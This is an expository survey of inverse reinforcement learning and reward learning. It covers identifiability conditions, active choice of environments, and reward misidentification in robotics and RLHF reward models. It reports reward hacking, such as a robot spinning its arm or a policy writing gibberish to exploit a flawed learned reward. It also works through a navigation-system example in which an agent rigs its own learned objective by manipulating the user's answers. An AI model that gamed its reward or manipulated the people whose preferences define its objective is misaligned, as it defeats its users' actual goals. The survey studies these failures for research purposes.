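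Researchers who know the reward can infer the expert's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they inferred from the servers' choices of direction how the servers thought each serve affected their chance of winning.

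Inferring the discount factor requires something that changes how much the future matters without changing the reward or the beliefs. For example, offering households the same sum today or in a year would vary only the timing. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Yao and colleagues (2024) that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factors. They also cite Abbring and Daljord (2020), who identify the discount factor under rational expectations by restricting the reward. In the insulation example, knowing the value of a year's saving would be enough to infer the discount factor if beliefs were accurate.

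### Why some results are more encouraging

The rank condition of Rolland and colleagues also covers strongly convex bonuses other than entropy, but the observer still has to know which bonus the expert has. The condition depends only on the dynamics and the discount factors, so meeting it does not show that the observer has chosen the right bonus.

Assuming the wrong bonus sometimes does little harm. Suppose the observer assumes a quadratic bonus in the two rooms, −½ Σ π(a|s)², instead of the entropy bonus. Heading for B 71% of the time then implies that the Q-values differ by 0.42 instead of 0.9. With experts at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the observer infers that staying in B is worth 0.47 more than staying in A, and that the button leading to B has a small bonus of 0.02. The true values are 1 and 0, but an agent with the inferred reward would still go to B after someone swapped the wires.

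The transfer bound of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour grows with the experts' regret under the inferred reward, so it allows for an imperfect fit. But it still assumes that the experts follow the known rule exactly under their true reward. If they instead worked against their true reward, the reversed reward would fit their behavior perfectly. The measured regret would then be zero even though the inferred reward had the wrong sign.

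The bound limits how much reward is lost, while the distance in Skalse and Abate's results ignores the scale of the reward. For example, if B is worth 0.01 more than A and the observer infers the opposite, the ranking is completely reversed, but an agent starting in A loses only 0.09.

Skalse and Abate's limits are worst cases over all possible rewards, so they don't show how large the errors usually are. They cite an empirical study by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), which found that wrong models of human choice can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models become more accurate.

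## How can the conditions be checked and missing data collected?

The rank test for two experts uses only transition probabilities and discount factors, so a laboratory can check, before observing either expert, whether two versions of a task would determine the reward. Other conditions require data, and some depend on facts that no record of behaviour contains.

| Question | What the observer needs to answer it |
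|---|---|
| Do these environments determine the reward? Would it transfer to a given new one? | The dynamics and discount factors |
| Are the estimated dynamics accurate enough for those tests? | Exploration data |
| Do the data cover a given policy? | The data, and the dynamics under which the policy would run |
| Do the experts share a reward? Does it depend only on the state? | Behaviour can refute this but not confirm it |
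| How does the expert turn rewards into choices? Is the normalisation true? | Evidence from outside the observed behaviour |

For deterministic tasks with a deadline, the graph test of Kim and colleagues needs only a list of which state-action pairs can follow which. A program can first check that every point in the graph can reach every other by searching from one starting point, once along the arrows and once against them. It then labels each point with its distance from the start. For each arrow, it adds 1 to the label at the tail and subtracts the label at the head. The greatest common divisor of the results equals that of all cycle lengths.

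For the nurse who alternates between day and night shifts, a search that starts from a day shift gives day shifts even labels and night shifts odd ones. Every arrow then gives an even number, so the graph fails the test. If she could sometimes work two day shifts in a row, the arrow from one day shift to the next would give an odd number, the divisor would fall to 1, and the graph would pass.

### When the dynamics are only estimates

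The rank of a matrix calculated from estimated dynamics is almost always as high as it can be. A lower rank requires exact linear dependence among the columns, and random estimation errors destroy that dependence.

Suppose each button in the two rooms has the other button's effect 10% of the time. Two experts with γ = 0.9 act in two identical copies of the rooms, so watching the second expert adds no information and the true rank is 2. The observer tries the buttons 200 times in each copy and finds that they work 88% of the time in one and 91% in the other. The estimated matrix has rank 3, so the reward appears identifiable. Solving the equations then gives log π, up to a constant, as with the expert that did not notice the swapped wires.

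Rolland and colleagues replace the rank with a margin. Let ε be an upper limit on the error in every estimated transition table, measured by the spectral norm, which is the most that the error can stretch a vector of length 1. Let σ be the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, and |A| the number of actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if

σ > ε√(2|A|) × max(γ₁, γ₂).

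With four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, σ must exceed about 0.025. (The theorem refers to an eigenvalue, but the matrix is not square, and the proof uses singular values.)

The proof uses Weyl's inequality: adding an error to a matrix changes each singular value by at most the norm of that error. The right-hand side of the test is an upper bound on the norm of the error in the whole stacked matrix. If σ exceeds this bound, the true matrix's second-smallest singular value must be positive, so the true rank is 2n − 1.

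In the example with unreliable buttons, σ is 0.044. This is below the threshold of 0.072 given by the larger of the two estimation errors (ε = 0.04), so the reward correctly fails the test. The original rooms with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 have σ = 0.33 and pass for any ε up to 0.18. With γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.89, σ is only 0.0075, and the pair passes only if ε is below about 0.004. Failing the test doesn't show that the reward is unidentifiable, because the true matrix may still have full rank. The test also assumes that the discount factors are exact, although a wrong γ could make two identical environments look different.

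The margin is a poor way to rank environments, and principal angles are better for comparing pairs. Swapping the wires gives σ = 0.2, which is lower than for γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, although the observer learns far more from the swap. The 0.2 comes from the direction that adds constants to the value functions, which errors in the transition probabilities cannot affect as long as the estimated probabilities sum to one. In the other directions, the smallest singular value after the swap is 1.8.

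Certifying a large environment can require a lot of data. Rolland and colleagues show that the necessary number of observed transitions grows with 1/ε². For a grid with 100 cells and four actions, their bound requires about 450 million transitions per action to guarantee ε = 0.01 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure. An observer who already knows that moves lead only to neighbouring cells should need far fewer transitions.

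### The recovery matrix in control theory

Control engineers often check identifiability from the recorded trajectory. In *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2021) assume that the expert minimises a weighted sum of known features, and they collect the conditions for optimal behaviour in a *recovery matrix*. The recording may stop before the task ends.

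Suppose a worker pushes a trolley towards a mark. At step t, the trolley is at distance xₜ and she moves it by uₜ, so xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ. She minimises the sum of qx² + pu², where q is her weight on distance and p her weight on effort. The observer sees two pushes, u₀ and u₁, with the trolley at x₁ between them. If the pushes are optimal, a small change to either one cannot lower her total cost. This gives one equation per push:

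2pu₀ + 2qx₁ + c = 0

2pu₁ + c = 0

The third unknown, c, is the *costate*. It measures how much her later costs would rise if the trolley were slightly further away when the recording stops, and it serves the same purpose as the value function v in the earlier sections.

The recovery matrix contains the coefficients of q, p and c. The weights are determined up to scale if the matrix's rank is one less than the number of features plus the number of state variables, which here means a rank of 2. When the trolley goes from 8 to 4 to 2, the equations give q = p/2. Longer recordings add rows, which cannot lower the rank, so an engineer can keep recording until the rank is high enough.

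If the trolley starts at the mark, the worker never pushes it. Both equations then reduce to c = 0, the rank is 1, and the recording contains no information about q or p. *Excitation*, the engineering term for the requirement that a recording contain enough variation, is a form of coverage.

As with the dynamics, the right rank doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate when measurements contain errors. If the observer misreads the middle position as 4.1 instead of 4, the estimate of q/p changes from 0.5 to 0.44. If the trolley goes from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2 and the observer makes the same 0.1 error, the estimate falls to zero, which would mean the worker doesn't care about distance. The rank is 2 in both cases, but the estimate is much less sensitive to the error when the movements are larger.

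The rank also cannot show that the worker plans as the observer assumes. In *receding-horizon control*, a controller plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again. A worker who looks only one step ahead and gives distance and effort equal weight also halves the distance with each push. An observer who assumes she plans for the whole task will still find q = p/2 with a perfect fit, even though she weights them equally.

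### Choosing environments for an optimal expert

If the checks show that the data are insufficient, the observer can often choose what to collect next. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how much an observer can learn by choosing the environments in which an optimal expert acts. They assume that the reward depends only on the state.

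Amin and Singh first separate the ambiguity that experiments can remove from *representational unidentifiability*, which remains whatever environments the expert is observed in. It covers the reward's scale, any constant added to it, and whether the expert is indifferent. They fix the scale and the constant by rescaling every reward to run from 0 to 1. An indifferent expert may behave exactly like one with real preferences, so a method that always recognised indifference would have to misjudge some experts who have preferences. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to give the right answer only when the true reward is not constant.

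All remaining ambiguity is *experimental unidentifiability*. An experimenter who can set any transition probabilities can reduce it as far as desired with two kinds of choice:

1. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the expert choose which state in each pair to stay in forever. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state.
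2. For every other state, the expert chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The value of α at which the expert switches gives the state's reward on the scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter searches for it by repeatedly halving the range, for all states at once.

With d states and a permitted error of ε, this takes on the order of log(d/ε) experiments. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and six for the gambles. Each choice reveals only which option is better, but the experimenter can turn these comparisons into a measurement by adjusting the gamble.

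Real experimenters don't have this much control. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't give a mouse a 37% chance of jumping to the far corner. For experimenters who can choose only from a restricted set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule: choose the environment whose least informative possible response would rule out the largest volume of the remaining rewards. Experiments have diminishing returns, because each can only rule out rewards that earlier ones have left. They use this to prove that the greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. With about 4.6 times as many experiments, the volume it is guaranteed to rule out falls short of the best strategy's by at most 1% of the initial volume.

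They tested the rule on a grid of 100 cells where the experimenter could build walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of many single-maze methods misestimated some cell's reward by more than 5. With the discount factor of 0.8 they used, an optimal agent prefers a cell with reward 1 to the cell with reward 10 only if it is at least 11 steps closer. The experimenter can find the distance at which the agent's preference switches by using walls to lengthen one route and shorten the other.

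### Exploring unknown dynamics

Amin and Singh's experimenter knows the environment's dynamics. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner knows neither the dynamics nor the expert's policy. It must explore a single environment, where it sees the results of its own actions and receives the expert's recommendation in each state it reaches.

One of the paper's examples has four paths leading to different objects. An expert who prefers the treasure may still recommend the path to the carrot if the path to the treasure rarely reaches it. The learner can find out how often a path reaches its object only by trying it. For each state and action, the paper bounds the error in the reward by two terms: the error in the expert's estimated policy, multiplied by the advantage, and the error in the estimated transition probabilities, multiplied by the value of the states to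 which they lead.

The simpler version of its algorithm, AceIRL, treats this uncertainty as a reward and plans a route that collects as much of it as possible. The full version instead chooses the route that it predicts will leave the least uncertainty after the next batch of exploration, and it ignores uncertainty that affects only clearly suboptimal policies. Both versions stop once an upper bound on the remaining error in the Q-values at the start of the task falls below a chosen level.

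That bound is cautious. For a task with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, at 90% confidence, the reward for an action in a given state and step counts as completely unknown until the learner has tried that action there about 180 times. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows with the fifth power of the task's length and the inverse square of the permitted error. Uniform sampling by a learner that can jump to any state requires the same order of samples.

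The experiments show a larger difference. The following table gives the average number of samples each method needed to find a policy with no more than 40% of the greatest possible regret, when the learner updated its plan every 50 episodes:

| Method | Four paths | Double chain |
|---|---|---|
| Full AceIRL | 10,780 | 11,580 |
| Simpler AceIRL | 24,180 | 16,240 |
| Random exploration | 17,840 | 23,640 |
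| Uniform sampling with jumps to any state | 1,900 | 1,980 |

In the four-path environment, going wherever uncertainty was highest worked worse than exploring at random. The full version did best of the three methods that had to move through the environment step by step, but it still needed over five times as many samples as a learner that could jump to any state. In randomly generated environments and a small grid, the three methods did about equally well.

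AceIRL improves coverage but not identifiability. It stops when the set of rewards that fit the estimates is close enough to the true feasible set. The true feasible set still contains the constant reward and every potential-based shaping of the true reward, and shrinking it requires a different environment.

### Choosing the environment where the current estimate would do worst

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose each environment after seeing what the expert did in the previous ones. They represent what the observer knows by a probability distribution over rewards. For each available environment, they find the policy with the lowest average regret under this distribution. They then send the expert to the environment where that lowest regret is highest:

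max over environments of (min over policies of the average regret).

Suppose the observer gives equal probability to the true reward in the two rooms and to the shaped reward from the earlier sections, which pays 9 for pressing "switch" in A. In the original rooms, the same policy is optimal under both rewards, so the lowest average regret is zero and another demonstration there would be pointless. After someone swaps the wires, staying in A has the lowest average regret. Starting from A, its regret is 9 under the true reward and zero under the shaped one, for an average of 4.5. The method therefore selects the rewired rooms for the next demonstration, where the expert heads for B, which is strong evidence against the shaped reward.

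In one example, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava. If the maze never changed, the expert would visit the same goal every time. By rearranging the maze over three rounds, the method located all three goals and most of the lava.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the lowest average regret is zero in every available environment, the average reward is good enough for all of them. They don't prove how many demonstrations it takes to meet this condition. Selecting an environment also requires a lot of planning, because the method has to evaluate every environment against many possible rewards.

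### Choosing the environment with the most information

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide the missing guarantee for entropy-regularised experts. In each round, the learner picks an environment from a fixed list and sees one or more demonstrations there. The aim is a reward that performs well in every environment on the list. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the dynamics and λ. Their tasks last a fixed number of steps and have no discounting.

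The information an environment provides can be measured by its curvature, which is the second derivative of the expert's best achievable value with respect to the feature weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used this curvature to judge how hard a reward's weights are to estimate. It is zero for potential shapings and for reward changes that affect only unreachable states.

For a single choice between two options, the calculation is short. Let p be the probability of the first option, and let x list the differences between the two options' expected features. The information is then

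p(1 − p)/λ × xxᵀ,

where xxᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in x.

Suppose the commuting driver dislikes each minute of moving by a and each minute of waiting in a jam by b, and the observer knows neither. The true values are both 1, and λ = 2.4. The lane takes 16 minutes of moving, and the main road takes 10, plus 20 minutes of waiting if there is a jam. The observer can watch her choose when the risk of a jam is 0%, 20% or 30%. Her margin in favour of the main road is 6a, 6a − 4b or 6a − 6b respectively.

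To choose the next demonstration, the algorithm calculates each environment's *information gain*. This is the largest ratio, over all directions in the weights, between the information the environment provides and the information already collected. After one demonstration at each risk level, using the true weights to calculate the curvature, the gains are:

| Risk of a jam | True margin | Chance of main road | Information gain | Gain after another demonstration with no jams |
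|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 92% | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 2 | 70% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 0 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The algorithm first returns to the road without jams and then moves to the 30% risk. The driver's choice is more predictable on the road without jams, so each demonstration there provides less information overall, but that road is the only environment that isolates a from b. The 20% risk scores lowest because its demonstrations largely repeat information from the other two.

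Villin and colleagues prove that, once the estimate is reasonably accurate, the regret from using it in each environment is at most that environment's information gain multiplied by a measure of estimation error that is the same for all environments. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the environment with the largest gain, which is also where a demonstration is most useful.

The calculation uses curvature, which depends on the weights that the algorithm is trying to find, so early estimates could lead it to choose the wrong environments. It therefore starts with a warm-up, visiting every environment in turn until the data contain enough information in every direction that the list can reveal. The information required grows with the fourth power of the task's length, and the number of rounds needed to collect it depends on the unknown reward. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues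 simply spent a third of the budget on the warm-up.

After the warm-up, the worst regret on the list shrinks in proportion to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of demonstrations. Halving the regret takes roughly twice as many demonstrations, compared with about four times as many under the earlier transfer guarantee of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. The rate does not depend on the length of the list, although a long list lengthens the warm-up. If only one of 100 environments is informative, visiting them in turn wastes 99 of every 100 visits, while the active rule keeps returning to the informative one.

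For an environment outside the list, the guarantee has an extra term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term measures how much behaviour in that environment depends on aspects of the reward that no environment on the list reveals. An observer who could watch the driver only on mornings without jams would never learn b, or her best route when jams were likely, however often she drove.

### How much the active choice saves

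The saving depends on the list. Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten environments with 20 states and 5 actions each. When all ten revealed the same information, active choice had no advantage. When they all differed from each other to a similar degree, the algorithm ended up visiting them about equally often. It helped most when some environments were nearly redundant and others unusual. The next table gives the worst regret, in hundredths, over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations:

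| Method | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Method of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Copying the expert from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Inferring a reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, copying the expert's actions gave better results in new environments than inferring a reward.

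The largest saving came from a set of 100 mazes, where active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same regret that visiting the mazes in turn reached with 100. The paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations is based on this result. But this variant had no warm-up, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The variant with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that active choice fills the largest gaps first anyway, which would make much of the warm-up unnecessary.

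The algorithm often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An entropy-regularised expert who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the cells within reach are worth the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues' own rule mostly avoids unsolvable environments, because no policy has much regret in them, and they consider this an advantage. But when the expert is entropy-regularised, avoiding these environments excludes some useful evidence. An optimal expert who could not reach a goal might do anything, so its behaviour would be much harder to interpret.

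All the experiments used small simulated environments and artificial experts who followed the assumed choice rule. Villin and colleagues extend the guarantee to experts who don't follow that rule exactly, for example because the learner has the wrong λ, but this adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. A person would also need time to adapt to each new environment. If changing the environment between demonstrations is impractical, the learner can choose the whole sequence of environments in advance by calculating the information as if the expert acted at random.

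### When the learner benefits from the answer

These algorithms choose environments for the information they provide, and their objective doesn't favor one inferred reward over another. The incentives change if the same agent collects the data and then earns reward according to the objective it has inferred. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies this case.

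Suppose a navigation system asks a driver whether she wants speed or scenery, and adopts her answer as its objective. It can score 10 points for a fast trip if she says speed and 6 for a scenic trip if she says scenery. If it asks her at home, each answer is equally likely, so its expected score is 8. It could instead drive her round the block first, which makes her late and lowers its score by 1 point under either objective. She then always asks for speed, so the system scores 9.

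A system that maximises expected reward will drive round the block. Whichever of the two objectives she really wanted, this detour earns 1 less than taking the fast road straight away. The system still chooses the detour because it scores each plan by the objective it will have adopted by the end.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the expected result of learning. In the example, the detour raises the probability of adopting speed from 50% to 100%, so the process is riggable. Normal Bayesian updating does not have this problem. If the update accounts for the fact that lateness always produces the answer "speed", that answer leaves both objectives equally likely.

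Unriggability concerns averages, so a system can still influence its objective in another way when the process is unriggable. Suppose that each morning one of the two roads is clear and the other is blocked, with equal probability, and the system can ask either of two friends what the driver wants. The first friend always names the trip that uses the clear road, and the second always names the trip that uses the blocked road. Whichever friend the system asks, each objective comes up half the time, so the process is unriggable. But by asking the first friend, the system can always get the objective that is easier to satisfy that morning.

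The stronger condition, *uninfluenceable* learning, rules this out. It requires the system to learn by updating its beliefs about a fact that its actions cannot change, such as what the driver wanted before the system asked. The observer must specify which fact that is and how the driver's answers depend on it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that her behaviour alone can't determine either one. If the specification is wrong, for example by treating an answer given under pressure as sincere, the system can again gain by applying pressure.

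## What do inferred objectives look like when the conditions fail?

Researchers can test reward inference on artificial tasks where they know the true reward but hide it from the learner. In many of these tests, the learned reward correctly predicts nearly all preferences in a fresh sample, but an agent that maximises it behaves badly.

### A small average error can hide a large one

Suppose a language model writes a good summary 50% of the time, a poor one 49.9% of the time and gibberish 0.1% of the time. The true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, respectively. A learned reward that is correct for both kinds of summary but assigns 2 to gibberish has an average error of 0.003 on this model's outputs. But a policy that maximises the learned reward writes only gibberish, so its regret is 2, the largest possible.

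As in the earlier bounds on coverage, the possible loss depends on how rare the rarest response is. If the average error is ε and the rarest response has frequency μ_min, then

regret ≤ ε/μ_min.

In the example, μ_min is 0.001, so an average error below 0.002 would rule out gibberish. A data distribution is safe in this sense if even its rarest response has a high probability relative to the error. Language models have far too many possible responses to meet this condition. A guarantee for them needs an assumption about how the reward generalises, usually combined with pessimism.

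*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, at any sample size, a fitted reward with a small error can still lead to a policy with a large regret. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that people choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Its root-mean-square error in reward differences, measured over the compared pairs, shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n) for n comparisons. But for every n above 1, there are problems in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1. With a pessimistic version of the same estimate, the regret shrinks at the √(d/n) rate, provided the data cover a good policy.

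*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example of how poor coverage can distort inferred rewards. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood puts its reward infinitely far above the first response's, because a larger gap always makes the recorded win more probable.

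The learned reward's accuracy would hardly reveal the problem. The reward predicts the wrong winner for one pair in 1,001, which lowers its accuracy on new comparisons by less than 0.05 percentage points. The logarithmic loss is more sensitive because it becomes infinite if the first response beats the third even once in the test data, but a test set of 100 comparisons has only about a 10% chance of containing that pair.

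If each pair keeps the same frequency, collecting more comparisons solves the problem because the estimates converge to the true rewards. The 2024 paper also proves that for any number of comparisons n above 500, the loss on new data can be arbitrarily large with a probability of at least 9%. Its proof uses a pair with a frequency of 1/n, which stays rare however large the dataset is. This resembles a dataset in which new comparisons keep introducing new kinds of response. The paper's remedy moves each label from 0 or 1 towards the model's prediction after every pass through the data, so the model learns from frequent comparisons and largely ignores rare ones.

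Seeing rewards directly does not remove the problem. In an example from *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020), one action yields a reward 99% of the time and a huge number of others do so 1% of the time, but the data rarely include the good action. If the data contain one trial of each of 10,000 bad actions, about 100 of them will have yielded a reward in their only trial. Choosing the action with the highest average reward would probably select one of these.

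Simulations show the same pattern. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the error in the reward's weights fell as the sample grew, but the regret of the policy that maximised the fitted reward stayed constant. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) reports training runs in which a policy's performance under the learned reward and its performance under the true reward moved in opposite directions, even with a KL penalty. Restricting the policy to actions that the dataset supports made them move in the same direction.

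Another protection, besides staying close to the data, is to make the reward model itself pessimistic, as Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) do in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They repeatedly generate several responses, find the one that the reward model scores highest, and lower its score relative to the scores of a reference policy's responses, while still requiring the model to fit the recorded comparisons. On a summarisation task, the summaries that the reward model picked from several candidates beat human-written ones 32.0% of the time before this adjustment and 39.2% after it. A policy trained on the adjusted reward without any KL penalty moved far from the data and still performed well. However, their theoretical guarantee compares the method only with policies that the dataset covers.

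### When a wrong feature tracks the right one

An inferred reward can also be wrong because two features nearly always vary together in the data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

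They trained an expert on the true reward and recorded its behaviour, replacing varying shares of its actions with random ones. The true reward then determined which of two recordings was better. A neural network learned a reward from 52,326 such comparisons, and a robot trained on that reward:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
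|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The failures came from the learned reward, not the training algorithm. In every task, the unsuccessful robot scored higher under the learned reward than the robot trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, for example, the unsuccessful robot averaged 45.0 and the other averaged 3.4.

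The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position are the same. A reward of minus the distance is −10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 at 10 cm behind it. A reward of minus the signed difference is −10, 0 and +10 at the same positions. The two rewards agree on every recording in which the spoon approaches from the front, but the second is higher behind the head than at the mouth.

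The reaching robot folded its arm and spun it. In the recordings, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the learned reward gave joint speed a small positive weight. Spinning produced speeds far outside the range in the data, and at those speeds even a small weight added a lot to the learned reward.

Joint angles and speeds have no effect on the true reward for the reaching task. When Tien and colleagues removed such distracting features from the reward model's inputs, the robot's performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing features did not help with the feeding task, because the misleading feature there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

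They also simulated people who chose noisily, gave less weight to early events, skipped pairs in which both recordings were bad, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Noisy choices and skipped pairs led to much worse behaviour than perfect labels, although the learned reward was at least as accurate on new comparisons. In one case, models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data.

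Tien and colleagues measured how far learned rewards were from the true reward. Rewards learned from imperfect labels were closer to the truth than those learned from perfect labels in the situations from the recordings, but further from it in the situations that the trained robots reached. A test set from the original recordings therefore gave better scores to the rewards that did worse in use.

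Another experiment removed information about the food, but not the spoon, from the inputs to the feeding robot's reward model. When the reward model had the food information, the robot succeeded 97% of the time, better than in the main experiment. Without it, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. The robot could therefore do the task without this information, but the reward model needed it to learn what the task was.

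### Finding the exceptions in a fixed dataset

If some recordings separate the misleading feature from the right one, asking people about those recordings first should help. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested this in six grid-world tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and becomes calm when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success, so a learned reward may be high whenever the agent stands still, even away from the goal. In the other three tasks, the goal has a typical position or colour in 90% of the training environments but not in the test environments.

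Their method, IMPEC, keeps the recordings in a ranked chain. It picks the next recording by how much its rank is expected to reveal about the reward. A person then compares that recording with one near the middle of the chain, and the process repeats in the half where the new recording belongs. If the chain already has 15 recordings, about four comparisons are enough to place the new one, and its place implies how it compares with all 15.

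With the same number of questions, IMPEC raised the average return from 12.9 under standard preference learning to 18.1 in the simplest water task, and from 8.7 to 17.7 in a task with lava. Every method did badly when the agent had to walk to a particular door. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how often, in five runs per task, the learned reward was based on the wrong feature. They describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and expect the method to be sensitive to noise in people's answers. A wrong answer early in the search would misplace a recording relative to many others. IMPEC also chooses only among existing recordings, so it cannot help if none of them separates the two features.

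### Reward models for language models

More recent results for language models show a similar gap between accuracy and behaviour. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, trained four kinds of reward model on comparisons between solutions to mathematical problems. They then used each one to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives averages over five sets of problems from outside the training data:

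| Reward model | Accuracy on new comparisons | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

Before this training, the language model answered 80.0% of the problems correctly. The first three reward models differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy, but the language models trained on them differ by almost 39 points. InfoRM compresses its representation of each response to discard irrelevant information. When it was used for training, the predicted reward and the share of correct answers diverged sharply. The comparisons in the test set came from solutions written in advance, but during training the language model began to write new kinds of solution.

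Yang and colleagues propose CausalRM, which divides the model's representation of a response into two parts, one meant for causes of human preference and the other for irrelevant features such as length. The reward depends only on the first part. A separate predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the second part, while training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail.

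In a test of CausalRM, the same stock opening phrase was added to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in a set of training dialogues, and to 30% of both in the test data. The standard model's accuracy was 11.4 percentage points lower than when it was trained on unaltered data, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. CausalRM's predicted reward for mathematical solutions also hardly changed with their length.

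These results are encouraging, but nothing in the training objective identifies the phrase as irrelevant. The phrase predicts preferences in the altered data, and the objective pushes predictive information out of the part meant for irrelevant features. CausalRM's robustness is therefore an experimental finding and is not guaranteed to hold for other misleading features.

A second dataset could provide the missing information. Suppose the phrase usually accompanied the preferred response in one dataset and the rejected response in another. A reward that relied on the phrase would then fail on one of the datasets, while a reward that relied on quality could fit both. Observing a second expert in a different environment rules out potential shapings in the same way. With a single dataset, a developer can instead penalise the reward model for depending on particular features. Yang and colleagues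 point out that this requires naming the features in advance, and developers cannot anticipate everything a language model might exploit.

### Recovering the objective of a trained language model

Researchers can also use IRL to try to recover the reward behind a language model trained with human feedback. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward, a linear function of a language model's internal representation of each sentence, to score non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin.

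In a simple version where each sentence described someone with a single adjective, the recovered reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90 as a toxicity classifier. Its Kendall rank correlation with the true reward was 0.40, which means that, if there were no ties, the two rewards put 70% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the main experiment, the recovered rewards correctly classified 84% of labelled sentences for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. They matched the labels slightly better than the original reward did, so they must have classified some sentences differently from it. Accuracy against the labels therefore doesn't measure how well the method recovered the training objective. The method also fitted the rewards to batches of 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences. A reward fitted to data sorted this way is likely to resemble a toxicity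 score, even if the original training also rewarded something else, such as relevance to the prompt.

Several rewards fitted about equally well. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the smaller model's recovered reward after each of 60 passes through the data. They show eight versions with F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, above 0.80. Some of these rewards mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly favoured non-toxic text. They consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the application. But an auditor who wants to know which objective the model was actually trained on cannot tell from the F1 scores.

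They also retrained the language models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output was 12.4% before any toxicity training, 6.7% after training on the original reward and 6.2% after training on a recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The close match for the larger model is weak evidence, because the original training had barely changed its behaviour.

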